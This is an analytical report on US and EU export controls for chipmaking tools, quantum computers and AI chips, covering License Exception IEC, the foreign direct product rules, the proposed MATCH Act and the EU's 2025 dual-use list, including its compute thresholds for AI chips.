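BIS was much more lenient about foreign nationals working in the United States. Under American law, showing them controlled technology counts as an export to their home country. Temporary residents earn more than half of American degrees in quantum science, and BIS concluded that a licence requirement for Chinese researchers and others from restricted countries would devastate the field. It let employers share quantum technology with these researchers, unless they were on a US blacklist, if the employers filed an annual report. Employers must also tell BIS within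 30 days when such a person leaves the job, though the person may already have taken the knowledge elsewhere by then.

### One machine, three destinations

Suppose an American company had an isotropic dry etching machine to ship on 6 September 2024. This type of machine uses gas or plasma to remove material sideways as well as downwards, and manufacturers need it to shape gate-all-around transistors.

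Germany had an equivalent control, so the company could send the machine there without a licence. The German buyer could later resell it to France on the same terms. Belgium, home to the chip research centre imec, is a Wassenaar member but was not in the table, so the company would have had to apply for a licence to sell there, which BIS would normally have granted. The company would also have needed a licence to sell to a Chinese buyer, and BIS would normally have refused it.

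The September rule changed little for China, because BIS had already restricted dry-etching machines in October 2023. It mainly affected allies. The United States created a licence requirement for them, then offered to lift it for those that adopted the same control in their own law. The incentive is mild, since an ally that declines faces paperwork and delay, and BIS expected the rule to produce only about 800 extra submissions. A government that had already agreed to the draft in Vienna had little reason to refuse, but the incentive would probably not persuade one that opposed the control.

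### Which countries qualified

Eight countries qualified for at least one item on the first day, according to BIS's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024). Only Britain and Italy qualified for every item. By 2 December, when BIS revised the table, 14 countries qualified for at least one item, and Finland, Norway and the Netherlands had also qualified for all of them.

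| Item | Eligible on 6 September 2024 | Added by 2 December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum computers; electron microscopes for chips | Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Spain | Denmark, Finland, Japan, Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Slovenia |
| Dry-etching machines | Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain | Denmark, Finland, Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Slovenia |
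| Know-how for gate-all-around transistors | Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Spain | Denmark, Finland, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Slovenia |
| Refrigerators for quantum computers | Britain, Germany, Italy | Finland, Netherlands, Norway |
| EUV masks; metal 3D printers; purified silicon and germanium | Britain, Italy | Finland, Netherlands, Norway |

The exception did not cover the Netherlands at first, although it had worked closely with the United States on lithography. It qualified for all the items in December, after introducing its second national list.

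All 14 countries are Wassenaar members, which is further evidence of where the draft came from. Neither South Korea, which is also a member, nor Taiwan was in the table. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC therefore could not use the exception to bring American dry-etching machines into their home countries.

BIS can update the table quickly. It added Japan to the row for quantum computers on 17 September, nine days after the Japanese controls took effect, and completed the formalities a month later in its *Updated License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024). Adding a technology to the Wassenaar list can take up to three years, according to CSIS, but much of that time is spent on drafting, which the experts had already done for these items.

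BIS's web page on the exception links to the December 2024 version. More countries may have become eligible since then, because the European Union put many of the same items on its common list in November 2025.

### "Wassenaar minus one"

While governments were writing these lists, officials and industry groups debated what should replace the blocked procedure in Vienna. One proposal was to keep the Wassenaar Arrangement but exclude Russia or proceed without its agreement. The European Commission favoured a mild version of this, a legal framework that would let EU countries adopt controls from the Wassenaar Arrangement even after a Russian veto. EU ministers considered the idea in May 2024 and asked for further analysis of a law for temporarily adding items to the common list.

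This would preserve much of the forum's value. Its experts would keep meeting, India and Türkiye could stay, and Taiwan, Singapore and Israel, which have similar lists, would still have one text to follow. Companies would also benefit. The Confederation of Finnish Industries complained that the deadlock was producing inconsistent national decisions, and the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU said that smaller firms struggled with the conflicting rules.

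Formally excluding Russia is much harder, since the forum has no rule for it, and CSIS warns that an attempt could alienate other members and leave the forum "minus several". Even if it succeeded, the other 41 governments would still need unanimity, and under the founding document they still could not direct the forum against China. Removing Russia's veto would help with items like quantum computers, on which most members seem to agree, but it would do little for a policy of keeping the largest possible lead over China.

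### A fifth regime

In a 2022 article called "COCOM's Daughter", Kevin Wolf, the former Commerce Department official, and Emily Weinstein, his colleague at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposed a new body with a broader purpose. A core group of allies would form a fifth export control regime alongside the existing four. It would adopt traditional controls that Russia and its allies were blocking elsewhere, and deal with matters outside the existing regimes' mandates, such as China's military-civil fusion, human rights abuses and supply chain security.

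Wolf repeated the case to the US Senate in February 2023, in *Plurilateral Controls and a New Export Control Regime Are Needed*. He argued that a control works for long only if every country that produces the item adopts it, because the United States rarely keeps a monopoly over a commercial technology. More than 30 countries had just coordinated outside the old regimes in response to the invasion of Ukraine. He feared that this cooperation would fade unless governments wrote it into their laws and routines.

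He also listed the objections he had heard: officials were already overstretched, nobody had a clear idea of which technologies to cover, and agreement on general principles tends not to last. Another objection was that a government that joined would have to restrict its own companies, while one that stayed out could let them take the sales that American firms had lost.

The most awkward objections concerned China. Beijing could tell developing countries that a club of rich countries was hoarding technology at their expense. Countries that depended heavily on Chinese trade feared retaliation against their companies. Many allied officials disliked singling out any country and preferred the country-neutral form of the existing regimes. CSIS found that European allies also feared for their trade and investment, because they expected Beijing to treat a new group openly aimed at China as a provocation.

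Wolf called the accusation of hoarding false, but accepted that the concerns as a whole were valid and said that governments could overcome them. He left the detailed answers to later work. Whether other countries would believe the accusation matters more than whether it is false, and the proposed mandate would make it easy to believe. But controls that name no country have not earned much goodwill either. China's Commerce Ministry protested against the Dutch and Japanese controls, although neither named China.

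Wolf was right that many allies had weak legal powers. European governments had used sanctions law for their export controls on Russia because their export laws rarely allowed such measures. The 2024 lists suggest he underestimated what allies could do about particular items, since Article 9 was enough for France and Spain. But he also wanted allies to be able to act quickly against named buyers, single out countries and restrict what their citizens do abroad, and a list of items gives them none of those powers.

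### Linked national lists

License Exception IEC follows a third approach, in which governments keep separate lists and reward one another for matching them. Wolf had made a similar proposal in his testimony, that allies with common standards should reduce the burden on trade among themselves. CSIS says that experts see such exceptions as the future of export controls, and that the arrangement already works as a multilateral regime in practice.

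The exception avoids several difficulties of creating a new regime. No government has to sign anything, found an institution or declare China a target. The British regulations, for instance, apply to exports to any destination. Countries can join for quantum computers and leave metal printers for later, as Canada and France did. One reluctant government cannot hold up the rest. In *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024), BIS described this flexibility as a strength and spoke of "broad technical agreement" among its partners.

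But BIS alone decides whose controls count as equivalent, and the partners have no vote on what the table lists. The exception does not oblige them to share information about refused sales or to consult before approving a sale that another partner has refused. Each government can also amend its list by itself, as France did in the Ministère de l'Économie's *Arrêté du 27 mars 2025 modifiant l'arrêté du 2 février 2024* (2025), so lists that match today may later differ. Miller & Chevalier point out that investors from eligible countries may still have to notify the US government before buying a stake in an American company that makes these items.

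Linked lists also need a common text, which Wassenaar's experts seem to have supplied so far. For newer technologies, countries would have to propose the text in Vienna, where Russia would see it, or draft it elsewhere. The approach is weakest when an important producer does not want the control. CSIS warns that Washington may then go back to applying US law to goods made abroad.

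## The foreign direct product rule and exemptions for allies

Less than three months later, Washington went back to applying US law to goods made abroad. On 2 December 2024, the day it enlarged the table for License Exception IEC, BIS issued rules that required a US licence for many chipmaking tools that foreign companies build abroad. It exempted exports from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, but not from South Korea or Taiwan. Two years later, Congress was preparing a law that would in effect put a deadline on the exemption.

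### How American law reaches a machine built abroad

Most governments require licenses only for exports from their own territory. American export law also applies to American goods and know-how abroad, and it can cover a foreign-made machine in two ways.

One way a foreign-made product can fall under US export controls is through its American content, which normally has to exceed a quarter of the value of goods bound for China. BIS has set the minimum at zero for some goods, including ASML's older immersion machines, so a single American component can be enough.

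This test applies only to foreign-made machines. Miller & Chevalier describe a February 2026 case in which Applied Materials and its South Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million. After BIS blacklisted a customer, the companies had moved assembly and testing of partly American-built equipment to South Korea and treated the finished machines as foreign. BIS considered the machines American, so their share of American parts was irrelevant.

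The other way is the foreign direct product rule, which concerns how the manufacturer made the item. BIS has written several versions, and each combines two tests:

- Under the product test, the item must be the direct product of specified American technology or software, or come from a factory where a major component, such as an essential machine, is a direct product of that kind.
- Under the destination or end-user test, the exporter must know, or have reason to know, that the item is going to a particular country or company.

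An item needs an American licence only if it meets both tests, so a German sensor may need one when it is sold to Huawei but not when it is sold to a Swedish carmaker. In June 2026 BIS fined the German engineering company Bosch about $36 million for sales to Huawei. Two of its German subsidiaries had made sensors and automotive software for Huawei using chipmaking equipment and microcontrollers derived from American technology. BIS found that Bosch's small team for American export controls had lacked the expertise in 2020 to deal with the rule, which was then new.

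### From Huawei to chipmaking tools

BIS wrote the Huawei version of the rule because blacklisting the company in 2019 had left a large gap. American companies needed a licence to supply Huawei, but TSMC could keep making Huawei's processors in Taiwan because they contained little American content. In May 2020 BIS extended its authority to chips that Huawei had designed and that foreign factories made with American equipment. In August it added chips that Huawei bought but had not designed. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September.

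In February 2022 BIS used the same method against Russia, and soon afterwards against Belarus. It exempted partner countries that were adopting similar sanctions. South Korea was not exempt at first, but became so in March after promising matching controls.

The chip rules of October 2022 added two more versions of the foreign direct product rule, for AI chips and for items going to Chinese supercomputers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also widened the version that applies to blacklisted companies. None of these covered foreign chipmaking tools as a class. In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), its rule of December 2024, BIS said it was going further because Chinese buyers had continued to purchase tools produced outside the United States.

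### What the December 2024 rules covered

BIS created two new foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment. One covers a list of advanced equipment, including certain etching, deposition, lithography and cleaning machines, sold to any buyer in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The other covers a much wider range of equipment, but only if one of the parties to the sale is marked "Footnote 5" on the Entity List. BIS gives this mark to organisations it links to advanced chipmaking in China.

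According to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), 16 organisations received the mark. BIS also added 140 organisations to the Entity List and put new controls on 24 types of tool and three types of software.

The most important change was to the product test. Under both new rules, a tool meets the test if it contains even one chip from a factory that uses American-derived machines. BIS presumes that this is true of every chip, because American tools are so common in chip factories. An exporter of a listed machine that contains a chip must therefore treat the machine as covered unless it can show otherwise. Modern chipmaking tools contain many chips, so hardly any listed tool could escape the rules on this test. BIS also reduced the minimum American content to zero for listed tools that contain an American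 chip.

Some changes dealt with evasion inside China. A company might make older chips in one building and advanced ones in the next, and order equipment only for the first. BIS told exporters to treat physically connected buildings as a single factory unless they could show that the building receiving the equipment was not used in advanced production.

### Why Japan was exempt and South Korea was not

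The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* lists the exempt countries: every EU member except Cyprus and Malta, plus Australia, Britain, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland. An exporter in one of these countries generally needs no American licence under the new tool rules, unless its parent company is from China or another embargoed country.

BIS gave two reasons for exempting these countries. Their governments belong to multilateral export control regimes, such as Wassenaar, and have the legal authority to control the important tools. Japan and the Netherlands had shown they had this authority by adopting their own controls in 2023. Requiring American licences from them anyway would have punished the two governments that had done most of what BIS asked.

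Countries could be exempt without actually having matching controls, however. Greece and Latvia were exempt although neither had qualified for License Exception IEC, which requires such controls. Neither country has large toolmakers, so exempting them had little downside.

Taiwan does not belong to Wassenaar, and China's objections make membership of any such regime unlikely, so it did not meet the first reason for exemption. South Korea's exclusion is harder to explain because it belongs to Wassenaar and the three other main regimes, and BIS did not discuss it by name. The most likely explanation is that Washington doubted whether South Korea could, or would, stop its exporters from selling the listed tools. On the day of the December rule, South Korea did not qualify for License Exception IEC for any item. Unlike Latvia, it has its own toolmakers, and foreign toolmakers also assemble equipment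 there.

Exporters in the countries BIS had omitted can still ship the listed advanced tools without an American licence if their government has "implemented equivalent controls". South Korea also gets better treatment than Taiwan under the Footnote 5 rule, because it is in a group of 37 close partners that get easier terms in many BIS rules. The table compares the requirements for exporters without a Chinese parent. Its middle column covers a new American category that includes ASML's older immersion machines.

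| Exporting from | Listed advanced tools, to any buyer in China | Tools in the new category, to a Footnote 5 buyer | Other covered tools, to a Footnote 5 buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan or the Netherlands | No US licence | No US licence | No US licence |
| South Korea | US licence, unless Seoul has equivalent controls | US licence, unless Seoul has equivalent controls | No US licence |
| Taiwan | US licence, unless Taipei has equivalent controls | US licence | US licence, unless the exporter's parent is from an exempt country |

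### The same machine from two factories

Suppose a Japanese company builds identical dry-etching machines in Japan and South Korea. It designed them without American technology and uses no American parts, but the controller chip comes from a factory in Taiwan that uses American equipment. A Chinese-owned manufacturer of advanced processors orders one machine from each plant.

Both machines meet the destination test because they are going to China, and the product test because of the controller chip. Before December 2024 neither would have been subject to American law, since the share of American parts was zero and the rules did not yet count a chip inside a tool.

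The company can ship the first machine from Japan without a US licence, though it needs an individual licence from METI. It needs a licence from BIS for the second machine, which BIS would probably refuse because the buyer makes advanced chips. If South Korea adopted an equivalent control on etching machines, the company would apply to the South Korean government instead.

The American government therefore does not need an ally's agreement to restrict exports from that country. It makes the licensing decisions itself until the ally is ready to make similar ones. Wassenaar could not have done this even without Russia as a member, because it has no power to subject one member's exporters to another's law.

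### High-bandwidth memory

The exemption covers only tools. BIS exempted no allied country from its control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory in nearly every AI chip for data centres, so the control fell mainly on South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung. BIS brought foreign-made HBM under the existing foreign direct product rule for AI chips, arguing that China's own AI chips depended on imported memory.

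The control applies to stacks with a memory bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, a threshold that every HBM stack in production exceeded. For example, a stack that delivers 300 gigabytes per second from 100 square millimetres has a density of 3. BIS chose density over bandwidth alone so that chip designers could not avoid the control by using more, smaller stacks.

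BIS presumes approval for sales to foreign-owned companies in China and denial for sales to Chinese ones. It also lets American and allied companies send stacks with a density below 3.3 to packaging plants in China without a licence, if an American or allied company owns the plant and the exporter tracks what comes back. The control does not apply to memory already packaged with a processor, which falls under the processor's limits instead. Chinese buyers could therefore still obtain HBM in Nvidia's H20 while that chip was legal. Memory suppliers did not have to comply until 31 December, which gave Chinese buyers four weeks to stock up.

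BIS also changed its definition of an advanced memory factory. The old limit, a half-pitch of 18 nanometres, did not measure the extra memory that manufacturers packed into a chip by redesigning or stacking its cells. Under the new definition, a DRAM chip is advanced if its memory cells are smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or it stores more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre.

### The affiliates rule and its two suspensions

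In September 2025 BIS tried to extend its blacklists to any company in which listed parties together held at least half the shares, directly or indirectly. Until then, a subsidiary of a listed company was usually free to buy unless BIS had listed it too. Under the new affiliates rule, if one listed company owned 30 per cent of a business and another owned 20 per cent, exporters would have to treat the business as listed.

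This mattered to allies because many of these subsidiaries are in their countries. One was Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker. BIS had blacklisted its Chinese owner, Wingtech, in December 2024. The affiliates rule also amended the part of the regulations that contains the foreign direct product rules, so those rules could also apply to a blacklisted company's subsidiary.

The rule was in force for about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year in November 2025, during trade negotiations between the United States and China. Miller & Chevalier expected it to take effect again automatically in November 2026 unless the talks caused another delay. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed that date to 10 January 2027 without giving a reason.

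China's commerce ministry announced a matching step on the day the extension took effect. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), China would extend the suspension of its own controls on 16 American organisations by two months, as part of an agreement from the two sides' eighth round of trade talks. Washington had thus made a security control part of a bargain with Beijing while pressing allies not to loosen theirs.

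### What the MATCH Act would require

Members of Congress who thought the exemption too generous proposed the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. Pete Ricketts, a Republican, introduced the Senate version with one other Republican and two Democrats. The text, U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), sets a timetable that starts when the bill becomes law:

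- Within 60 days, the Commerce and State departments list the tools to control and the factories to cut off.
- Within 90 days, they tell Congress which allies have agreed to matching controls.
- Within 150 days, Commerce restricts American tools, and the two departments certify for each ally either that it has matching controls or that diplomacy has failed.
- They may extend the certification deadline once, by up to 90 days, for an ally that is taking verifiable steps to comply.

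If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, allies would have until 30 May 2027 to comply, or until 28 August with the full extension. If an ally missed the deadline, Commerce would have to bring that ally's tools under American law and impose the controls itself, though the Senate text sets no date for those regulations. Commerce could lift its controls once the ally adopted its own, but would have to restore them if the ally later weakened its rules.

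The 2024 exemption depended on whether a government had the authority to control tools. Under the MATCH Act, the government would also have to use that authority to refuse sales. The bill calls for licence requirements "with a policy of denying" applications for all of China, except for existing factories that foreign companies own and run there. Dutch and Japanese officials decide case by case, so neither country's current system would qualify. The covered tools include all immersion lithography machines, so the Dutch would have to refuse sales they may approve today to Chinese factories that make older kinds of chip.

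For some Chinese companies, the bill goes further and would block any item subject to American law, as well as servicing, including remote software updates and training. These companies are Huawei, SMIC, Hua Hong, the memory manufacturers CXMT and YMTC, every Chinese maker of chip tools, and any company that has a joint venture or research agreement with one of them. A foreign product would be subject to American law if it had any American content or a chip presumably made with American technology.

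Except for the tools it names, the bill exempts equipment that China can already make well. To qualify, suppliers in China and other adversary countries must be able to meet 75 per cent of those countries' demand for a tool, and advanced chipmakers elsewhere must be content to use it. Officials must judge this as of the date of enactment, so if a Chinese company produced a good etching machine in 2028, foreign machines of that type could remain controlled even though Chinese factories no longer needed them.

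### The path into the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to BillTrack50. It worked from a substitute text proposed by Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, 2026). Supporters then chose to attach it to the annual National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress was certain to pass.

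In July the MATCH Act and two related bills were set to go into a package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. One of the related bills, the Chip Security Act, would require security mechanisms for detecting smuggled chips, according to Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*. The other, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. The B200, a Blackwell chip, already exceeds the limits for case-by-case review that BIS set in January 2026, so this bill would mostly prevent the administration from relaxing its policy again.

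Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026). The White House also opposed the bills, Semafor noted, but in August three conservative groups urged House leaders to keep them in the final defence bill.

On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for adding chip measures to the defence bill for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that his was the last approval needed to attach all three bills. House and Senate leaders had already agreed and expected to release the combined text within days. As of 5 December, Congress had not held the final vote, and the MATCH Act could still change from the version Ricketts introduced.

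### The argument over coercion

Supporters of the bill begin with the risk that Dutch and Japanese toolmakers could make the sales that American companies are barred from making. FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an endorsement from a hawkish Washington advocacy group, calls this "the allied gap". A deadline gives a reluctant government a reason to close the gap, since most governments would rather license their own companies than let Washington do it.

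There is some evidence that this works. South Korea adopted controls on Russia in 2022 and then got its exemption. The Dutch added the older immersion machines to their control list in September 2024, eleven months after BIS had claimed authority over some sales of them. But both governments were asked for a modest addition to a policy they already supported. The MATCH Act would have the Dutch stop judging each sale on its merits, a practice they have defended as a principle, and stop servicing machines ASML has already delivered.

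Europe's early reaction suggests that this is a much harder demand. When EU trade ministers met on 30 November 2026, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch in opposing the bill, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relays a Politico report. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said, "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed." Germany's interest is partly industrial, because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML with essential components. ASML gets about a fifth of its sales from China, and JPMorgan estimates that the controls could cut its 2028 revenue by 10 per cent, according to 葉's *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (2026).

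Šefčovič also said that Europe's controls were effective and that there was "no leakage". This does not really answer the bill's supporters, who object mainly to sales that European governments knowingly allow. Better enforcement of the existing European rules would not settle the disagreement, which is about how much China should be able to buy.

The bill's Senate text describes a diplomatic agreement, with positive incentives, as "the best and most sustainable path", but it offers no particular incentive and only requires officials to outline some for Congress. A fixed deadline may strengthen the American negotiators, who can truthfully say that the law leaves them little choice. The White House has already told the Europeans that the bill is Congress's own initiative, a senior European official said in 葉's report. The deadline would also leave the negotiators with less to offer a government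 that was willing to meet most of the American demands.

Critics have good reason to worry about trust. Washington has twice suspended the affiliates rule during talks with Beijing, and since January 2026 it has been willing to license H200 sales to China. A Dutch minister could fairly ask why ASML should give up Chinese customers permanently while American policy on Nvidia changes with the negotiations. The bill partly meets this objection, because it would bind American toolmakers to the same policy of denial and make it harder for a president to give up the controls in a deal.

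Critics also warn that foreign companies will design American parts out of their products, as satellite makers did after the United States tightened its controls in 1999. That made sense under the ordinary content rule, because a toolmaker could escape American law by keeping American parts below a quarter of a machine's value, but it is much less useful against the rules of December 2024. Under those rules, replacing an American controller with a Japanese one does not help if the Japanese one contains a chip made on American equipment, and BIS presumes that every chip is made that way.

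To escape the rule, a toolmaker would need chips from a factory with no American-derived machines. Hardly any such factory exists, and China is trying hardest to build one. The threat of applying the rule is therefore powerful in the short term, because it is difficult to evade. Over a decade or more, it gives European and Japanese companies a reason to develop replacements for the American machines in chip factories. If they did, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA would lose customers far beyond China.

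## The European Union's control list of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, the European Union's common control list included for the first time chip technology that the Wassenaar Arrangement had not adopted. Less than two years earlier, the European Commission, which maintains the list, had written that the Union had almost no power to set common controls independently of the multilateral regimes. The 2026 version also included such technology. It was ten days old when Maroš Šefčovič said on 30 November 2026 that Europe's export controls were effective. He also offered Washington closer coordination "through dialogue and on an equal footing", according to Xinhua.

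### How a veto in Vienna froze the list in Brussels

The common list is Annex I of the Dual-Use Regulation of 2021, and every member state must require export licences for the items on it. The Commission normally updates it once a year by adding what the regimes have agreed. If Russia blocked an item at Wassenaar, the EU could not add it to the list, though the Dutch or Spanish government could still control it under national law. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (January 2024) describes one narrow exception, for cyber-surveillance tools, though nobody had yet tried to use the exception.

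The White Paper adds little independent evidence about the vetoes. The Commission wrote only that Russia "is reported" to have blocked important controls, citing Kevin Wolf's 2023 Senate testimony. The Union is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, though 26 of its 27 countries are, and the confidentiality rule would have kept those governments' accounts out of a public document. By September 2025 the Commission was stating without qualification that the regimes had made few changes in 2024 because of Russia's behaviour since the invasion of Ukraine.

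The Commission was more worried about what member states were doing in the meantime. Some had begun to adopt national lists under Article 9 of the regulation, and Article 10 lets other member states apply those lists too. The Commission found several weaknesses in this system:

- A government did not have to consult anyone before adopting a list, even though other countries' companies might suffer if a foreign government retaliated.
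- It could not tell whether other member states had taken up its controls, or whether they were approving the exports it wanted to stop.
- Most member states applied other countries' lists, or planned to, through private letters to individual exporters. Companies that received no letter might not know that a control existed.
- Some governments had no legal power to adopt a national list at all.

A company in a strict country could also lose business to a competitor in a lenient one, which might discourage governments from adopting controls. SIPRI likewise found that poor coordination made the EU's controls less effective.

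Member states did not agree on a common position before meetings of the regimes. The Commission warned that this left individual countries exposed to pressure from allies who wanted new controls and to threats of retaliation from the countries targeted. It named no country, but the description fits the Netherlands, which had faced both over ASML.

### Article 17 and the notice of 23 May 2025

The Commission saw two ways to put the blocked items on the common list. It could propose a change to the regulation, but the European Parliament and the Council, made up of member states' ministers, would both have to adopt it, which often takes more than a year. Or it could adopt a delegated act by itself, under a power the legislators had given it, and the act would take effect unless Parliament or the Council objected.

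A delegated act would be quicker, but Article 17 of the regulation requires changes to the list to conform to commitments that member states have "accepted as members" of the multilateral regimes or taken on by ratifying a treaty. In January 2024 the Commission evidently thought the blocked items did not yet meet this condition. It wrote that it could consider a delegated act if member states were later able to confirm such commitments.

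They did so sixteen months later, and the Commission then moved quickly:

- On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement".
- On 5 June the Commission sent the documents to Parliament and the Council, and on 12 June it consulted the Dual-Use Coordination Group, in which national experts sit.
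- On 8 September it adopted the new list.
- Parliament and the Council then had two months to object, and neither did.
- The list appeared in the Official Journal on 14 November and took effect the next day.

The procedure took less than six months from the member states' notice, and no national parliament had to vote. The resulting *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) combined the few changes the regimes had agreed on in 2024 with a much larger set of controls on quantum computers, chipmaking equipment, advanced chips and metal 3D printing.

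### Is a commitment that Wassenaar never adopted a Wassenaar commitment?

The European Commission interprets the power in Article 17 as covering commitments that member states have made as members of Wassenaar, even if the Arrangement has not yet added the items to its own list. It explains this in the memorandum attached to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025).

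The wording of the article gives this reading some support, because it refers to what member states have accepted, not to what a regime has decided. Governments can negotiate a text in Vienna and promise one another to apply it, even if a single member prevents the Plenary from adopting it. The Arrangement's founding document allows this, since each state may control more than the list contains. Governments outside the Union also appear to have made the same promise. The British licensing office wrote in 2024 that Britain and a number of like-minded countries had committed to new entries on quantum computers and chips, many of which later appeared on the EU's list.

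However, the Arrangement decides everything by consensus, so what a state accepts "as a member" most naturally means what the members have agreed together, and here they had agreed nothing. The Commission's reading also makes it hard to say what the condition excludes. If a promise among some of the members is enough, the 26 EU countries in Wassenaar could add anything to the list by first promising each other to control it. The Union would then have a general power to set its own controls, which the Commission said in 2024 that the Union lacked.

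Cyprus poses a smaller difficulty because it does not belong to Wassenaar and so cannot have accepted anything as a member, although the notice covered all the member states. This may be why the notice includes the word "also". But Cyprus has always had to apply Wassenaar's decisions through the common list, and Article 17 does not require every member state to belong to every regime.

The Commission's reading is defensible, but its strength depends on facts that are still confidential. If the member states made their commitments together with other Wassenaar members, on texts drafted by the Arrangement's experts, then the commitments have a real link to the forum and lack only Russia's agreement. If the member states made them only to each other, the mention of Wassenaar is little more than a formality. The British statement and the numbering of the new entries both suggest the first possibility.

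Law firms and academics have described the update more directly than the Commission has. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* says the regimes had not agreed on the items, and reports that Šefčovič presented the update as a significant shift away from relying on international consensus. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* describes the items as risks on which the regimes could not reach unanimity but which EU member states had endorsed. Neither source questions the update's legal basis.

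Parliament and the Council could have defended the limits of the power they had delegated, but they chose not to. That settles the political question, but the EU's courts can still annul a delegated act that exceeds the delegated power. An annulment would hurt the Netherlands most, because it has taken the newest immersion lithography machines off its national list. If a court struck out the EU entry for those machines, no Dutch or EU list would cover them until the Dutch minister restored the national entry.

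### The 500 series

The Commission numbered the new items differently to keep them apart from the regimes' entries. Every code starts with a digit for the category, such as 3 for electronics, and a letter for the type of item, such as A for equipment and components or B for the machines that make and test them. The next digit shows where the control comes from: 0 for Wassenaar, 1 for the missile regime, 2 for the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and so on. The new items have a 5 in that position, as in 4A506, the code for quantum computers.

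The rest of each code follows Wassenaar's numbering closely. Wassenaar's entry for integrated circuits, 3A001.a, ends at item 14, and the corresponding new entry, 3A501.a, starts at item 15. Wassenaar's list of chipmaking equipment ends at the letter j, and the new types of equipment start at k. The new entries for amplifiers, electronic assemblies and machines for growing layers of crystal also continue Wassenaar's numbering. If the Arrangement adopted these items, the Commission could in most cases update the code by changing only the 5 to a 0. The drafters seem to have written the entries for Wassenaar's list but been unable to add them to it.

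The list's old and new lithography controls now appear on consecutive pages. The old entry, from Wassenaar, still uses the formula that leaves immersion machines uncontrolled, while the new one uses the stricter formula and overlay limit from the 2023 Dutch regulation. The Dutch control, which had applied only to exports from the Netherlands, has become law in all 27 member states, so a machine delivered to a factory in Germany would also need a licence to be exported from there to a country outside the EU.

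The annex's heading still describes the whole list as implementing "internationally agreed dual-use controls" and names Wassenaar among the sources. For the 500 series, this description is true only if agreement among some of a forum's members counts as international agreement.

### Which AI chips need a European licence

Entry 3A501.a.16 covers any integrated circuit with a total processing performance of 6,000 or more. The European Commission defined the measure in almost the same way as BIS:

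total processing performance = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length.

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is most of what a chip does when it runs an AI model. The score includes a factor of 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores. If it can work at several bit lengths, the exporter uses the highest score.

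The exporter must also ignore the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. This rule keeps the score of Nvidia's A100 below the limit. Its ordinary speed of 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second gives a score of 4,992, while its advertised sparse speed of 1,248 trillion would give 9,984.

The table compares the European entry of November 2025 with the limits BIS published in October 2023 for data-centre chips going to China. The third row shows an imaginary chip, made by cutting an H200 into three equal parts.

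| Chip | Total processing performance | Performance density | Above the US limits? | Above the EU limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | No | No |
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Yes | No |
| One third of an H200 | 5,277 | 19.4 | Yes | No |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |

The European entry is looser than the American one in that its limit is a quarter higher, which exempts the A100. It also has no test of performance density, so a manufacturer could avoid it by selling several smaller chips in place of one large one. But the European entry is broader in that it covers chips whether or not they are for data centres, and it applies to exports to every country outside the Union, though general authorisations can spare exporters an individual application for some items and destinations.

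The official text also contains an error in one of its two examples of chips that reach the limit of 6,000. The first chip does 750 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which is correct, since 750 × 8 = 6,000. The second does 300 trillion at 16 bits, but 300 × 16 is only 4,800, the American limit. The right figure would be 375 trillion. Somebody probably took a text written for the American threshold, raised the limit and corrected only one of the examples. An exporter who relied on the wrong example would conclude that the A100, which does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, needs a licence.

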